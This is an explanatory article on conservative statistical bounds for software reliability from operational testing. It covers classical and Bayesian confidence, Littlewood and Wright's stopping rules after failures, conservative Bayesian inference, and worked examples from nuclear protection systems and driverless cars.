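# How failures, consecutive failures and the number of tests change conservative bounds on software reliability

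## Testing software as it will be used, and what a conservative claim is

Operational testing means running software on test cases chosen at random, with the same frequencies they will have in real use. The results can be used to estimate how often the software will fail in use. Most software testing is meant to find bugs, so good testers concentrate on odd inputs and extreme values, but the number of bugs they find does not show how often the program will fail in use. Operational testing matters most for safety-critical software, where someone has to argue, before the software enters service, that its failures will be rare enough.

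A nuclear reactor's shutdown system is a good example because its job is simple to describe. It does nothing for nearly all of its life, but occasionally the sensor readings show a plant state that requires the reactor to shut down safely and stay shut down. Engineers call this a demand, and the system either meets it or fails. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, worked out how many demands such a system should meet on a plant simulator.

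Here one demand is one test. More generally, a test is any unit of operation that either succeeds or fails. Control software reads its inputs repeatedly, so a single test case may have to include a whole sequence of readings. In an example from *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a program reads two variables in each of 100 cycles, so each test case consists of 200 numbers. The operational profile gives the probability of each possible test case occurring in use.

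A program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until someone fixes the fault. We still describe failure with a probability because nobody knows beforehand which inputs cause failure or when they will arrive. The failure probability, x, is the total probability, under the operational profile, of all the inputs on which the software fails. It therefore depends on the setting as well as the program, and the same program can be very reliable for one user and unreliable for another.

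Test results bear on x only if the test cases follow the real profile and something (a person or another program, which testers call the oracle) recognises each failure. The error from small departures from these conditions is sometimes easy to bound. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if the test generator's only flaw is that it leaves out certain cases, the estimate of x is too low by at most the probability of those cases in use.

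Three counts summarise a series of tests: the number of tests n, the number of failures s, and the number of consecutive failures r. A failure is consecutive if it comes directly after another failure. Suppose ten tests go success, failure, failure, failure, success, success, failure, success, success, success. Then n = 10, s = 4 and r = 2, because only the second and third failures come directly after another failure.

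The likelihood is the probability of the observed results for a given value of x. If the tests are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chances for the next, every success contributes a factor 1 − x and every failure a factor x:

L(x) = xˢ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ˢ

Under independence, the count r has no effect, so four failures in a row are exactly as damaging as four spread over a year. Littlewood and Wright call independence an idealisation, but a reasonable one for a reactor shutdown system, because demands come far apart in time and there is little reason to expect any trace of the last demand in the system or its surroundings after the reactor restarts.

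### Two meanings of confidence

Suppose the software's failure probability, x, must be at most b, the required bound, and all n tests succeed. Statisticians measure the strength of the case that x ≤ b in two different ways, and they call both "confidence".

The classical answer starts from the possibility that the test has misled everyone. If x were worse than b, the chance of n successes in a row would be less than (1 − b)ⁿ. When that chance is tiny, unacceptable software would very probably have shown itself. To claim the bound at a classical confidence level C, the tester needs enough tests that

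(1 − b)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

For b = 10⁻³ and C = 99%, this gives 4,603 failure-free tests, the figure that Littlewood and Wright cite for the reactor. For small b, the requirement is close to 3/b tests at 95% and 4.6/b at 99%, so a bound ten times smaller requires about ten times as many tests. If the oracle is imperfect and catches only 90% of failures, b becomes 0.9b in the formula, and the requirement rises from 4,603 tests to 5,115.

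The classical level describes how hard the test was to pass by luck. It doesn't give the probability that x ≤ b, and it uses no information about the software itself. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with two programs that must meet the same bound of 10⁻⁴. One is small and simple, and a competent team has inspected it thoroughly. The other is large and comes from a company notorious for poor work. At a fixed classical level, both need the same number of successful tests, although most people would want stronger evidence before accepting the second.

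The Bayesian answer can treat the two programs differently. Since nobody knows the failure probability, the assessor treats it as a random quantity, X, and describes what the evidence supports before testing by a prior distribution, which spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible values of X. After the tests, Bayes' theorem reweights each value by its likelihood, and the result is the posterior distribution. The confidence c that the software meets the bound is then the share of the reweighted total that lies at or below b:

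c = P(X ≤ b | test results) = E[L(X); X ≤ b] / E[L(X)]

Here E[L(X)] is the average of the likelihood over the prior, and the numerator is the part of that average that comes from values of X up to b. Confidence in this sense is a probability about the program. From here on, "confidence" has this meaning, and a classical confidence level is always labelled "classical".

The two approaches can give almost the same number, which is partly why people confuse them. With a uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over all failure probabilities from 0 to 1, 4,602 failure-free tests give 99% confidence in a bound of 10⁻³, one fewer than the classical count. But this prior, often taken as a statement of ignorance, gives X only one chance in a thousand of being below 10⁻³ before any tests are run, and hardly anyone would submit a shutdown system for testing while believing that.

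Even if there is a true probability of 99% that the system's probability of failure is below b, the remaining 1% covers every value from b up to certain failure. So, as Littlewood and Wright stress, confidence in a bound is not enough to calculate the chance that the system will get through a year's demands.

### Claims from a partly stated prior

The Bayesian method needs a prior, which is hard to obtain in practice. A full distribution requires infinitely many statements, one for each range of values that X might fall in, and experts find it hard to make even one or two of them with any confidence. Analysts usually choose a family of curves that is easy to calculate with and fit it to whatever the expert did say. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, object that the curve then contains assumptions nobody has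 justified. Those assumptions would have little effect if data were plentiful, but safety-critical software produces few failures or none, so the conclusion can depend heavily on the assumptions.

The licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in Britain in the early 1990s showed how unclear such judgments can be. The software of its main protection system was originally meant to have a failure probability no worse than 10⁻⁴, but industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this strongly enough. The final safety case used 10⁻³ instead, which was sufficient partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues observed that it was unclear how confident the assessors had been in either figure, or how confident they needed to be.

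Their paper introduced conservative Bayesian inference, or CBI. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence can support. Infinitely many priors agree with those beliefs, and CBI finds the one that gives the least favourable result after the tests. If that result is good enough, the missing details of the prior do not matter, because no way of filling them in could give a worse result.

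Bishop and colleagues applied this to the chance that the next demand fails. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that X is below 0.0005 and claims nothing more about it. Before any tests, the worst case is that the other 1% of the probability falls on software that always fails, so the expert must assume a chance of about 0.0105 that the next demand fails, about twenty times 0.0005. Fifty failure-free demands reduce this to 0.00057, because software that always fails could not have passed them, and the worst case now puts that 1% on software that fails much less often.

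For a claim about a required bound, the usual starting belief has the form

P(X ≤ ε) = θ

Here ε is the engineering goal, a failure probability well below b that the developers aimed for, and θ is the assessor's probability, before testing, that they reached it. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest that an assessor might base θ on the fraction of earlier, similarly verified systems that proved free of safety faults over long operation, then lower it to allow for doubts about the records. Failure-free simulation could raise it again. θ is still a judgment, and the whole method depends on it, but an assessor can defend one number like this to a regulator in a way that nobody can defend an entire probability distribution.

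### The failure-free result for independent tests

Zhao, Robu and colleagues proved the general theorem for this kind of belief, whether or not any tests fail. When no test fails, a short argument is enough. The likelihood is (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as x grows, and ε lies below b. We need to place the prior probability so that confidence in X ≤ b is as low as possible.

The share θ must lie between 0 and ε, and all of it supports the claim. It supports the claim least at ε, where the likelihood is smallest. The other 1 − θ must lie above ε. Any of it between ε and b would also support the claim, so in the worst case all of it lies beyond b. There, it weakens the claim most where the likelihood is greatest, which is as close to b as possible.

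The worst-case prior therefore has two points, θ at ε and 1 − θ just above b. ("Just above" is a limit. At b exactly the claim would be true, so no single permitted prior reaches the minimum, though some come as near to it as one likes.) Dividing the weight for the claim by the weight against it gives the odds after n successes:

c / (1 − c) = [θ / (1 − θ)] × [(1 − ε) / (1 − b)]ⁿ

The first factor is the odds before testing. The second comes from the tests, since each success multiplies the odds by a number slightly greater than 1. The doubtful part of the prior is just beyond b, rather than at a disastrous value like one failure in ten, because a long run of successes can barely distinguish software that narrowly misses the bound from acceptable software. Software that failed one time in ten would have failed early in testing.

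An example from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, supplies realistic numbers. The assessor is 75% confident that a system that acts only on demand meets an engineering goal of ε = 10⁻⁵, and the required bound is b = 10⁻⁴, the limit for Safety Integrity Level 4 in the international standard IEC 61508. The odds before testing are 3 to 1. For 95% confidence they must reach 19 to 1, so the tests have to multiply them by 19/3, or about 6.33. Each success multiplies them by roughly 1.00009. Hence

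n = ln(19/3) / ln[(1 − 10⁻⁵) / (1 − 10⁻⁴)] ≈ 20,500

Confidence is 88% after 10,000 tests, about half the number needed to reach 95%. Going from 95% to 99% takes about 18,300 more tests, for a total of about 38,800.

The same formula shows how much the answer owes to the two prior numbers. These are the failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence in b = 10⁻⁴:

| Prior confidence θ | ε = 0 | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
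|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 51,400 | 57,100 | 102,800 |
| 0.50 | 29,400 | 32,700 | 58,900 |
| 0.75 | 18,500 | 20,500 | 36,900 |
| 0.90 | 7,500 | 8,300 | 14,900 |

Once the goal is ten times stricter than the bound, making it even stricter reduces the number of tests only slightly. Even a goal of perfection, ε = 0, reduces the 20,500 tests by only about 2,000. A goal close to the bound requires many tests, because they have to distinguish between two nearly equal failure probabilities. If b is below ε, no number of successes supports the claim, because the assessor has given no reason to think that the software is better than ε, and in the worst case it is not.

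The classical rule requires 29,956 tests to claim this bound at 95% confidence, whatever the assessor believes about the software. CBI, though conservative, requires fewer tests than that if the assessor's θ is above about 0.56 (with ε = 10⁻⁵), and more if it is lower. After 29,956 tests without failure, the worst-case confidence is 99.3% for an assessor who began at θ = 0.9 but only 62% for one who began at θ = 0.1. The classical level is 95% for both, so it cannot distinguish the carefully inspected program from the dubious one.

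Fitting a convenient full prior to the same belief greatly reduces the testing required. Salako and Zhao used a curve from the Beta family, the standard choice for probabilities, setting its first parameter to 0.03 and adjusting the second until 75% of the belief lay at or below 10⁻⁵. With that prior, fewer than 1,200 failure-free tests are enough for 95% confidence, a reduction of more than nine-tenths. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the shape of the curve, which places more than half of the belief on failure probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰. Someone with good evidence for that assumption could fairly use it, but here it came from the choice of formula and the assessor never claimed it.

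Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the assessor's real beliefs are the constraints, here the single statement about ε and θ, and that the worst-case prior is only a cautious way of completing them. No sensible person believes what the two-point prior states, that the failure probability must be either exactly 10⁻⁵ or slightly above 10⁻⁴. As the assessor adds justified statements, the set of permitted priors shrinks, and in the limit the result becomes that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

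They also stress that a prior is the worst case only for a particular claim, set of test results, set of beliefs and model of how failures occur. If any of these changes, a different prior may be the worst. Someone who wants a conservative figure for the chance of surviving the next thousand demands therefore has to find the worst-case prior for that claim, and can't safely reuse the one that was worst for confidence in b.

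This also applies to the 20,500 tests, which are enough for an assessor who starts with those beliefs, sees no failure, and is certain that the tests are independent. If one test fails, the likelihood changes shape and the two points may have to move. If several fail, it may matter whether the failures came separately or together. If the assessor suspects that one outcome can influence the next, even an unbroken run of successes has more than one explanation. In these cases the same claim may need a different number of tests, and it may be that no number is enough.

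## How many more tests each failure costs when tests are independent

Good software often fails an acceptance test. A program with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ is ten times better than a required bound of 10⁻³, but it has a 37% chance of failing at least once in the 4,603 demands that the classical rule prescribes. If it fails, someone has to decide what it must do to be accepted.

Littlewood and Wright took up this question because one of them had taken part in discussions about the software-based primary protection system of a nuclear reactor. The utility used qualitative arguments to support its licence application, but also offered the regulator a statistical demonstration. The system would have to handle 5,000 simulated demands without failing, which would support a failure probability of 10⁻³ at a classical confidence level of slightly more than 99%. The target was modest because a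 simpler system without software backed up the primary one, as at Sizewell B. The two systems at Sizewell B together needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, typically made up of 10⁻³ from the primary system and 10⁻⁴ from the secondary, according to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

If a demand failed, the utility would have to find and remove the fault, because the regulator would not accept a protection system with a known fault, however good its statistics. One proposal was to restart the same test from zero on the repaired version. Littlewood and Wright suspected that this could be too lenient, even though it gave no credit for successes before the failure. If the owner can restart the test as often as necessary, the system will eventually pass, even if nobody repairs it. Software with a failure probability just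 above 10⁻³ gets through 4,603 demands without failure about once in a hundred attempts, and would take about 99,000 demands on average to achieve such a run.

### What the counts give under a uniform prior

Littlewood and Wright used the uniform prior, for an assessor who has no usable information about the software. Its density is constant, so after n independent tests with s failures the posterior density is just the likelihood, xˢ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ˢ, divided by the area under it. Statisticians call this curve the Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution. Confidence in the bound b is the share of the area that lies to the left of b:

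c = ∫₀ᵇ xˢ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ˢ dx / ∫₀¹ xˢ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ˢ dx

Because the order of independent results doesn't matter, the assessor can work out before testing begins how many tests each number of failures requires. For each s, the assessor increases n until c reaches the required level. The second column of the table gives Littlewood and Wright's totals for 99% confidence in 10⁻³, including the failed tests, and the third column gives the difference from the row for one failure fewer.

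| Failures s | Total tests n | Added by the last failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | |
| 1 | 6,635 | 2,033 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 1,767 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 1,639 |
| 4 | 11,600 | 1,559 |
| 5 | 13,104 | 1,504 |
| 9 | 18,778 | 1,381 |

Each additional failure requires fewer extra tests than the one before, because the random variation in a count grows roughly as the square root of the count. Software exactly at the bound fails once in a thousand tests on average. In 4,602 tests it would fail 4.6 times on average, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of no failures. In 18,778 tests it would fail 18.8 times on average, with the same chance of nine or fewer failures. To support the bound, the observed number of failures must be so far below this average that chance would rarely produce the gap. The required gap is 4.6 failures when s = 0 and only 9.8 when s = 9.

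Each further failure therefore requires another 1,000 tests, in which borderline software would fail once on average, plus some extra tests to widen the margin. The number of extra tests keeps shrinking, and the hundredth failure requires about 1,120 more tests, including the 1,000.

This reasoning about borderline software is really the classical calculation, and there is an exact link between the two. The Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) curve is also the distribution of the (s + 1)th smallest of n + 1 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. That number exceeds b exactly when at most s of the n + 1 numbers fall below b. So

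1 − c = P(at most s failures in n + 1 tests, if each fails with probability b)

The classical rule also limits this chance to 1%, but for n tests rather than n + 1. The two methods therefore differ by one test for any number of failures, which Littlewood and Wright prove by repeated integration by parts. With one failure, the classical total is 6,636 tests.

### The length of the next test

The totals give a stopping rule. After each failure, the assessor subtracts the number of tests already run from the total required for the new number of failures. The result is the number of further tests that must all succeed.

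If the first failure comes on test 1,000, the repaired software needs 6,635 − 1,000 = 5,635 more successes, about a thousand more than the original test required. If it comes on the first test, the software needs 6,634. A failure on test 4,602, when one more success would have been enough, leaves 2,033 to do. The second test is as long as the first if the failure comes on test 2,033, longer if it comes earlier and shorter if it comes later.

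The same subtraction applies after each later failure. Suppose the first failure comes on test 1,200, which leaves 5,435 tests to do. (Littlewood and Wright print 5,335, a subtraction error.) If the software fails again 2,500 tests later, it has run 3,700 tests with two failures and needs 8,402 − 3,700 = 4,702 more successes. This process may never end. If the software fails more often than the bound allows, the number of successes it still needs tends to grow as testing continues.

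The rule helps good software much more than bad. If repairs leave the failure probability unchanged, a program with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ has a 63% chance of passing the first test and an 87% chance of passing by the end of the second. For a program with a failure probability just above 10⁻³, the second test raises the chance of passing only from 1% to 1.6%, whereas restarting from zero would raise it to 2%.

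The 1.6% is still more than the 1% that 99% confidence allows, which matters to anyone who uses the classical figures. Running 6,636 tests with one failure gives 99% confidence only if the tester planned from the start to run that many. A tester who would have stopped after 4,603 successes gave the software two chances to pass, and each further extension adds another. The Bayesian confidence doesn't change with the tester's plans, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the results.

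### When the claim is about future operation

Because confidence in a bound does not give the chance of getting through a year's demands, Littlewood and Wright worked out a second stopping rule for claims about future operation. The requirement is now that the next m tests all succeed with at least a stated probability. To find this probability, one averages (1 − x)ᵐ over the posterior. After n tests without failure, the uniform prior gives

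P(next m tests succeed) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

For a fair comparison, they chose claims that 4,602 failure-free tests are just enough to support. These are a 99.0% chance of surviving the next 46 tests, a 90.2% chance for the next 500 and an 82.2% chance for the next 1,000. The requirements start level and then separate quickly:

| Failures s | Bound of 10⁻³ | Next 46 tests | Next 500 tests | Next 1,000 tests |
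|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 9,450 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 14,298 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 | 19,147 | 19,852 |
| 9 | 18,778 | 46,239 | 48,241 | 50,372 |

For claims about future operation, every failure costs more than the whole original test. Even if the software fails on test 4,602, it needs another 4,627 successes before anyone can claim a 99% chance of surviving the next 46. Littlewood and Wright prove that this happens whenever the claim covers more than one future test. The longer the future period, the more each failure costs. (These figures still depend on the uniform prior, and under the worst-case priors of Salako and Muhammad the totals are between five and eleven times as large.)

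The number of extra tests each failure requires differs between the two kinds of claim because they depend on different features of the posterior. When m is small, the chance of a failure in the next m tests is close to m times the average value of X, and that average is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The first failure doubles the numerator, so the total number of tests has to roughly double to keep that chance the same. The second failure brings the total to about three times the original, and each further failure adds about the same number of tests.

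Confidence in a bound b depends only on how much of the posterior lies above b. A longer record makes the posterior narrower, so its mean can move towards b while 99% of its area stays below b. The mean is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ after 4,602 tests with no failures, and about 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ after 18,778 tests with nine failures. Both records give 99% confidence in a bound of 10⁻³, but the chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands is 82% after the first record and 60% after the second.

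Littlewood and Wright prefer the rule based on future operation for safety-critical systems. They argue that the regulator and the utility want to know how the system will perform, and they also like that a failed test always leads to a harder one. Their preference seems right when the system's working life is known well enough to choose m. If a regulator states the requirement only as a bound, systems with very different prospects can meet it at the same confidence.

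### Fixing the fault and starting again

The people who wanted to restart the count argued that a repaired program is a new program, and its reliability is as unknown as the original's was. They therefore thought it cautious to assume complete ignorance and require the original test again.

Littlewood and Wright reply that an early failure should leave the assessor more pessimistic than if they knew nothing about the system. The failure may be a sign of poor development or of a system that is too complex, and removing one fault corrects neither. Restarting the count discards the evidence of the failure along with the earlier successes. They suggest that some of this evidence might count even against a completely new system, if the same team were to build it or the problem had proved hard.

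For a claim about a bound, restarting is more lenient if the failure came before test 2,033, which is also when bad software is most likely to fail. If a program with a failure probability just above 10⁻³ per test fails during its first series of tests, the failure comes before test 2,033 about 88% of the time, compared with about half the time for a program at 10⁻⁴. For the claims about future operation, restarting is more lenient no matter when the failure comes.

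Littlewood and Wright treat the software's failure probability as unchanged after the developers remove a fault. This may seem too harsh, because removing a fault should improve the software. They give no credit for the repair without evidence of its effect, because nobody knows how much the fault contributed to the failure probability. They cite evidence, published by E. N. Adams in 1984, that the contributions of individual faults can differ by several orders of magnitude and can be very small, so even a perfect repair might improve the software by almost nothing.

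This is cautious only if the repair does no harm. A repair that fails to remove the fault leaves the failure probability unchanged, and regression testing (rerunning earlier test cases after a change) would probably reveal that the fault is still there. But a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that could make the software. Littlewood and Wright admit that their model is "not sufficiently conservative" for this reason. They thought modelling the repair itself was worth trying, but expected it to be difficult and did not attempt it.

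If the software fails on test 4,602, the rule for the bound requires only 2,033 more tests, and those are the only tests run on the repaired version. On their own, they give 87% confidence in 10⁻³. The rest of the 99% comes from tests of the version before the repair.

An assessor who worries about both poor development and a bad repair could require the longer of the remainder from the table and a fresh run of 4,602 successes. The rule for future operation already has this effect, because it requires at least 4,602 successes after a failure in all three cases above. The repaired version must therefore pass the full original test itself, and the earlier failure still counts against it.

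### Running tests in batches

The stopping rule assumes that the tester draws demands at random and runs them in the order drawn. But for the reactor, it was easier to generate all the demands beforehand and run them in batches, one type of event at a time. This was because the engineers had defined the operational profile in two stages, first by type of event, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, and then by details such as the size and position of the break.

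In that case the tester must finish all the tests before applying the rule. Suppose that 230 of the 4,602 demands are pipe breaks and that the tenth of these causes the only failure. If the tester runs the pipe breaks first, the failure comes on test 10, and stopping there would leave 6,625 tests to do. If the pipe breaks come last, the same failure comes on test 4,382 and leaves 2,253. The program and the test cases are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the order of the tests. A tester who stops early in the first case has also run only ten pipe breaks, which are not a representative sample of the demands the reactor will face.

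Once all 4,602 demands have run, they again form a random sample from the whole profile, whatever their order, and the totals in the table apply. The next test has 2,033 demands if one of them failed and 3,800 if two did. The tester must also complete any later test that is run in batches. For example, if one of the 2,033 demands fails, the tester runs the rest of them before starting a third test of 1,767.

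This works only if the order of the tests cannot affect their results. ONR therefore insists that every statistical test begin with the system in an identical state, which can be hard to arrange. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the example of Linux, which leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers. Data from the previous run can therefore survive a restart.

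### What acceptance tests now do about failures

Current nuclear guidance calls for engineers to correct a fault and test again, but it seldom specifies how many tests the repaired version needs. In the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), eleven regulators and technical organisations recommend statistical testing where practicable and estimate that a claim of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence takes about 50,000 tests with no failure. Their section on statistical testing gives no corresponding figure for a test record that contains a failure.

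ONR says the same claim needs about 46,000 failure-free tests. Its guide requires developers to correct any failure found in dynamic testing (testing that runs the software) and to retest the revised version. If independent checks find a significant number of faults, the operator must also re-examine how the software was produced, in case similar errors have arisen elsewhere, and then repeat the checks sufficiently. The guide treats failures as evidence against the software, as Littlewood and Wright wanted, but it leaves the inspector to judge how much repetition is sufficient.

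In practice, engineers restart the count. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes EDF Energy's tests of a device that raises an alarm when strain readings change too quickly. The engineers ran more than 3,000 tests of about a minute each, and the device missed some changes that were only just fast enough to require an alarm. The cause was an undocumented feature that rounded a time setting down to a multiple of five seconds. The engineers reconfigured the device and ran a new set of tests, with no failures.

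Restarting probably did little harm here. The device was one of two in a chain that needed a failure probability of 10⁻², so each had a stricter target. If that target was, say, 5 × 10⁻³ and both rounds had 3,000 tests, the combined record would support it at 99% confidence with up to 17 failures in the first round. Restarting is more serious when the planned test is barely long enough to support the claim, as it was for the reactor.

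The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 has a similar all-or-nothing rule. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the required driving distance as −ln(α)/A, where A is the acceptable rate of hazardous events and α is one minus the classical confidence level. The vehicle fails the test if one such event occurs before the end. Littlewood and Wright derived the same formula for software that runs continuously, with hours in place of distance. Showing with 99% confidence that the software fails less than once per 1,000 hours takes 4,605 hours without failure. They calculated that one failure raises the total to 6,638 hours. Allowing no events makes the test as short as possible, but it also makes a good system more likely to fail the test.

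Where some failures are tolerable, the tester can allow for them from the start. Roltsch (2025), in *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing*, compares acceptance tests for a system that must average at least 500 hours between critical failures, and whose buyer would like 1,500. At a classical confidence level of 80%, a test that allows no failures lasts 805 hours, and a system that averages 1,500 hours between failures has about a 42% chance of failing it. Allowing one failure lengthens the test to 1,497 hours and reduces that risk to about 26%. Roltsch accepts that the software will change during testing, since every repair creates a new configuration, and warns that repairs can introduce defects, so reliability may not improve over time.

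Some of the tests in this comparison also carry earlier results forward, including failures, much as Littlewood and Wright recommend. One of them combines the operating time and failures from a preliminary assessment with those from the acceptance test. At the 70% level, it requires 602 hours in total and allows one failure, while the classical test requires the same time but allows none. The difference comes from the prior. One failure in 602 hours gives 70% confidence if the prior density is proportional to one divided by the failure rate, which gives much more weight to rates near zero. With the flat prior that Littlewood and Wright used for continuous operation, the same claim after one failure would require about 1,220 hours.

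## How much a failure costs when prior beliefs are only partly specified

The last comparison showed that the effect of a failure depends heavily on the prior. An assessor who can justify neither prior needs a figure for this effect that does not depend on choosing between them.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) provides one. As before, the assessor states a probability θ that the software meets an engineering goal ε. This was enough while no test failed, but after a failure the assessor also needs a lower limit p_l, the smallest failure probability they consider possible:

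P(X ≤ ε) = θ and P(X ≥ p_l) = 1

### The formula with failures

As x grows, the likelihood xˢ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ˢ falls steadily if there are no failures, but with failures it rises from zero to a peak at x = s/n, the observed proportion of failures, before falling. The worst-case prior may therefore have to put its probability at different values of x once there are failures.

Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst-case prior still has only two points, one on each side of the gap between ε and b. It puts the share θ at x₁, the point between p_l and ε where the test results are least likely. Because the likelihood has a single peak, x₁ is always either p_l or ε.

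The remaining probability, 1 − θ, goes at the point above b where the likelihood is greatest. If s/n is below b, that point is just above b, as it was without failures. If s/n is above b, the point is s/n itself, and the assessor's confidence falls below its initial value, θ.

For s/n below b, the odds that the software meets the bound are

c / (1 − c) = [θ / (1 − θ)] × (x₁/b)ˢ × [(1 − x₁) / (1 − b)]ⁿ⁻ˢ

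When s = 0, the middle factor disappears and x₁ is ε, which gives the failure-free formula again. Let K be the odds the assessor needs divided by the odds before testing. For small probabilities, the total number of tests is then very nearly

n ≈ [ln K + s × ln(b/x₁)] / (b − x₁)

Published figures confirm this. Zhao and colleagues considered driverless cars with θ = 0.9, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and p_l = 10⁻¹⁵, counting each mile as a test and each fatal accident as a failure. They found that demonstrating a bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence takes 3.88 billion miles in total if there is one fatal accident, and demonstrating a bound of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ at the same confidence takes 78.9 billion miles if there are 43. The formula gives the same totals, with x₁ equal to p_l in both cases.

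### The price of one failure

Each failure adds ln(b/x₁) to the top of the fraction, so its price in extra tests is about

ln(b/x₁) / (b − x₁)

We can measure the effect of a failure by how many successes it takes to offset it. Each success multiplies the odds by about 1 + (b − x₁), which is barely more than 1, while a failure multiplies them by x₁/b, which can be very small.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its driverless car has at most a 10⁻⁸ chance of a fatal accident per mile, close to the rate for American drivers in 2013. The assessor is 90% sure that the car meets a goal a hundred times stricter, ε = 10⁻¹⁰, and assumes that the chance is no lower than 10⁻¹⁵. For 95% confidence, the odds must rise from 9:1 to 19:1, so ln K = ln(19/9) ≈ 0.75.

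With no fatal accident, x₁ is 10⁻¹⁰ and the formula gives about 75 million miles. After one accident, x₁ is 10⁻¹⁵, so b/x₁ is ten million, its natural logarithm is 16.1, and the total rises to about 1.7 billion miles. The table compares totals from the formula with those for the uniform prior at the same bound and confidence.

| Fatal accidents s | Miles, worst-case prior | Miles, uniform prior |
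|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 million | 300 million |
| 1 | 1.69 billion | 474 million |
| 2 | 3.30 billion | 630 million |
| 3 | 4.91 billion | 775 million |
| 10 | 16.2 billion | 1.70 billion |

With no accidents, the assessor's 90% belief in the goal reduces the required distance to a quarter of what the uniform prior requires. After one accident, the worst-case total is three and a half times the total under the uniform prior, and after ten it is more than nine times. Each further accident adds about 1.6 billion miles under CBI, while the distance it adds under the uniform prior falls towards 1/b, or 100 million miles.

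If the accident happens at 75 million miles, just as confidence reaches 95%, confidence drops to about two in a million. It is still only 2% when the car has driven a billion miles in total. It reaches 50% at about 1.39 billion miles and returns to 95% at 1.69 billion, more than twenty times the distance driven before the accident.

The reason is that the worst-case prior allows only two explanations of the record, and the record would be very unlikely under either. A car at the lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would have a 1.7-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident in 1.69 billion miles. A car just beyond the bound would average about 17 fatal accidents in that distance, with a 0.8-in-a-million chance of exactly one. Confidence depends on how these two probabilities compare.

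A car exactly at the engineering goal would have a 14% chance of one accident in the same distance, so a single accident would be unremarkable. But the assessor said only that the car was probably at the goal or better, which leaves open that it is far better. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal is so safe that it would almost never have an accident in that distance.

With θ = 0.75 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the protection system needed 20,500 failure-free tests for 95% confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴. If one test fails and the assessor can justify a lower limit of 10⁻⁹, the same arithmetic shows that the system needs about 133,600 tests in total.

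### Which beliefs matter after a failure

Without failures, the share θ sits at the engineering goal ε, so the total depends on ε but not on the lower limit p_l. After a failure, θ normally moves to p_l, which replaces ε in the formula. In the driving example, relaxing the goal from 10⁻¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁻⁹ raises the failure-free distance from 75 to 149 million miles but leaves the distance after one accident at 1.69 billion miles.

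Prior confidence in the goal still matters after an accident, but relatively less. Reducing θ from 0.9 to 0.1 adds about 440 million miles to both the failure-free distance and the distance after one accident, which makes the first seven times as long but the second only a quarter longer.

The lower limit determines most of the total after an accident. These are the distances for the driving example with one accident:

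| Lower limit p_l | Total miles |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 540 million |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.00 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.69 billion |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 2.84 billion |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 5.14 billion |
| 0 | no distance is enough |

The number of extra miles required after a failure depends on the logarithm of the lower limit, p_l, so each tenfold reduction in p_l adds about 230 million miles. An assessor can therefore be wrong about p_l by a factor of a thousand without changing the order of magnitude of the answer. If p_l is set to zero, however, the claim becomes impossible to support.

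An assessor who assumes that the software can't be better than 10⁻¹² needs fewer tests after a failure than one who allows that it might be perfect, even though the first assumption sounds more pessimistic. A low value of p_l is therefore the cautious choice, and an assessor has to justify any higher one.

For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from statistics on accidents caused by hardware failures, since a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway even if all the software is perfect.

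They also considered a company that has driven a long way without a fatal accident, then has one, blames bad luck and asks to continue testing. For each accident-free distance, they found the strictest bound it supported at a given confidence, then calculated how many more miles the company would need to support the same bound again.

The extra miles the company needs after the accident at first increase with the length of its accident-free record, because a longer record supports a stricter claim, which the company must then support again. With the paper's values (θ = 0.9, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, p_l = 10⁻¹⁵) and 95% confidence, the requirement peaks at about 66 billion extra miles, then falls steeply to about 9 billion.

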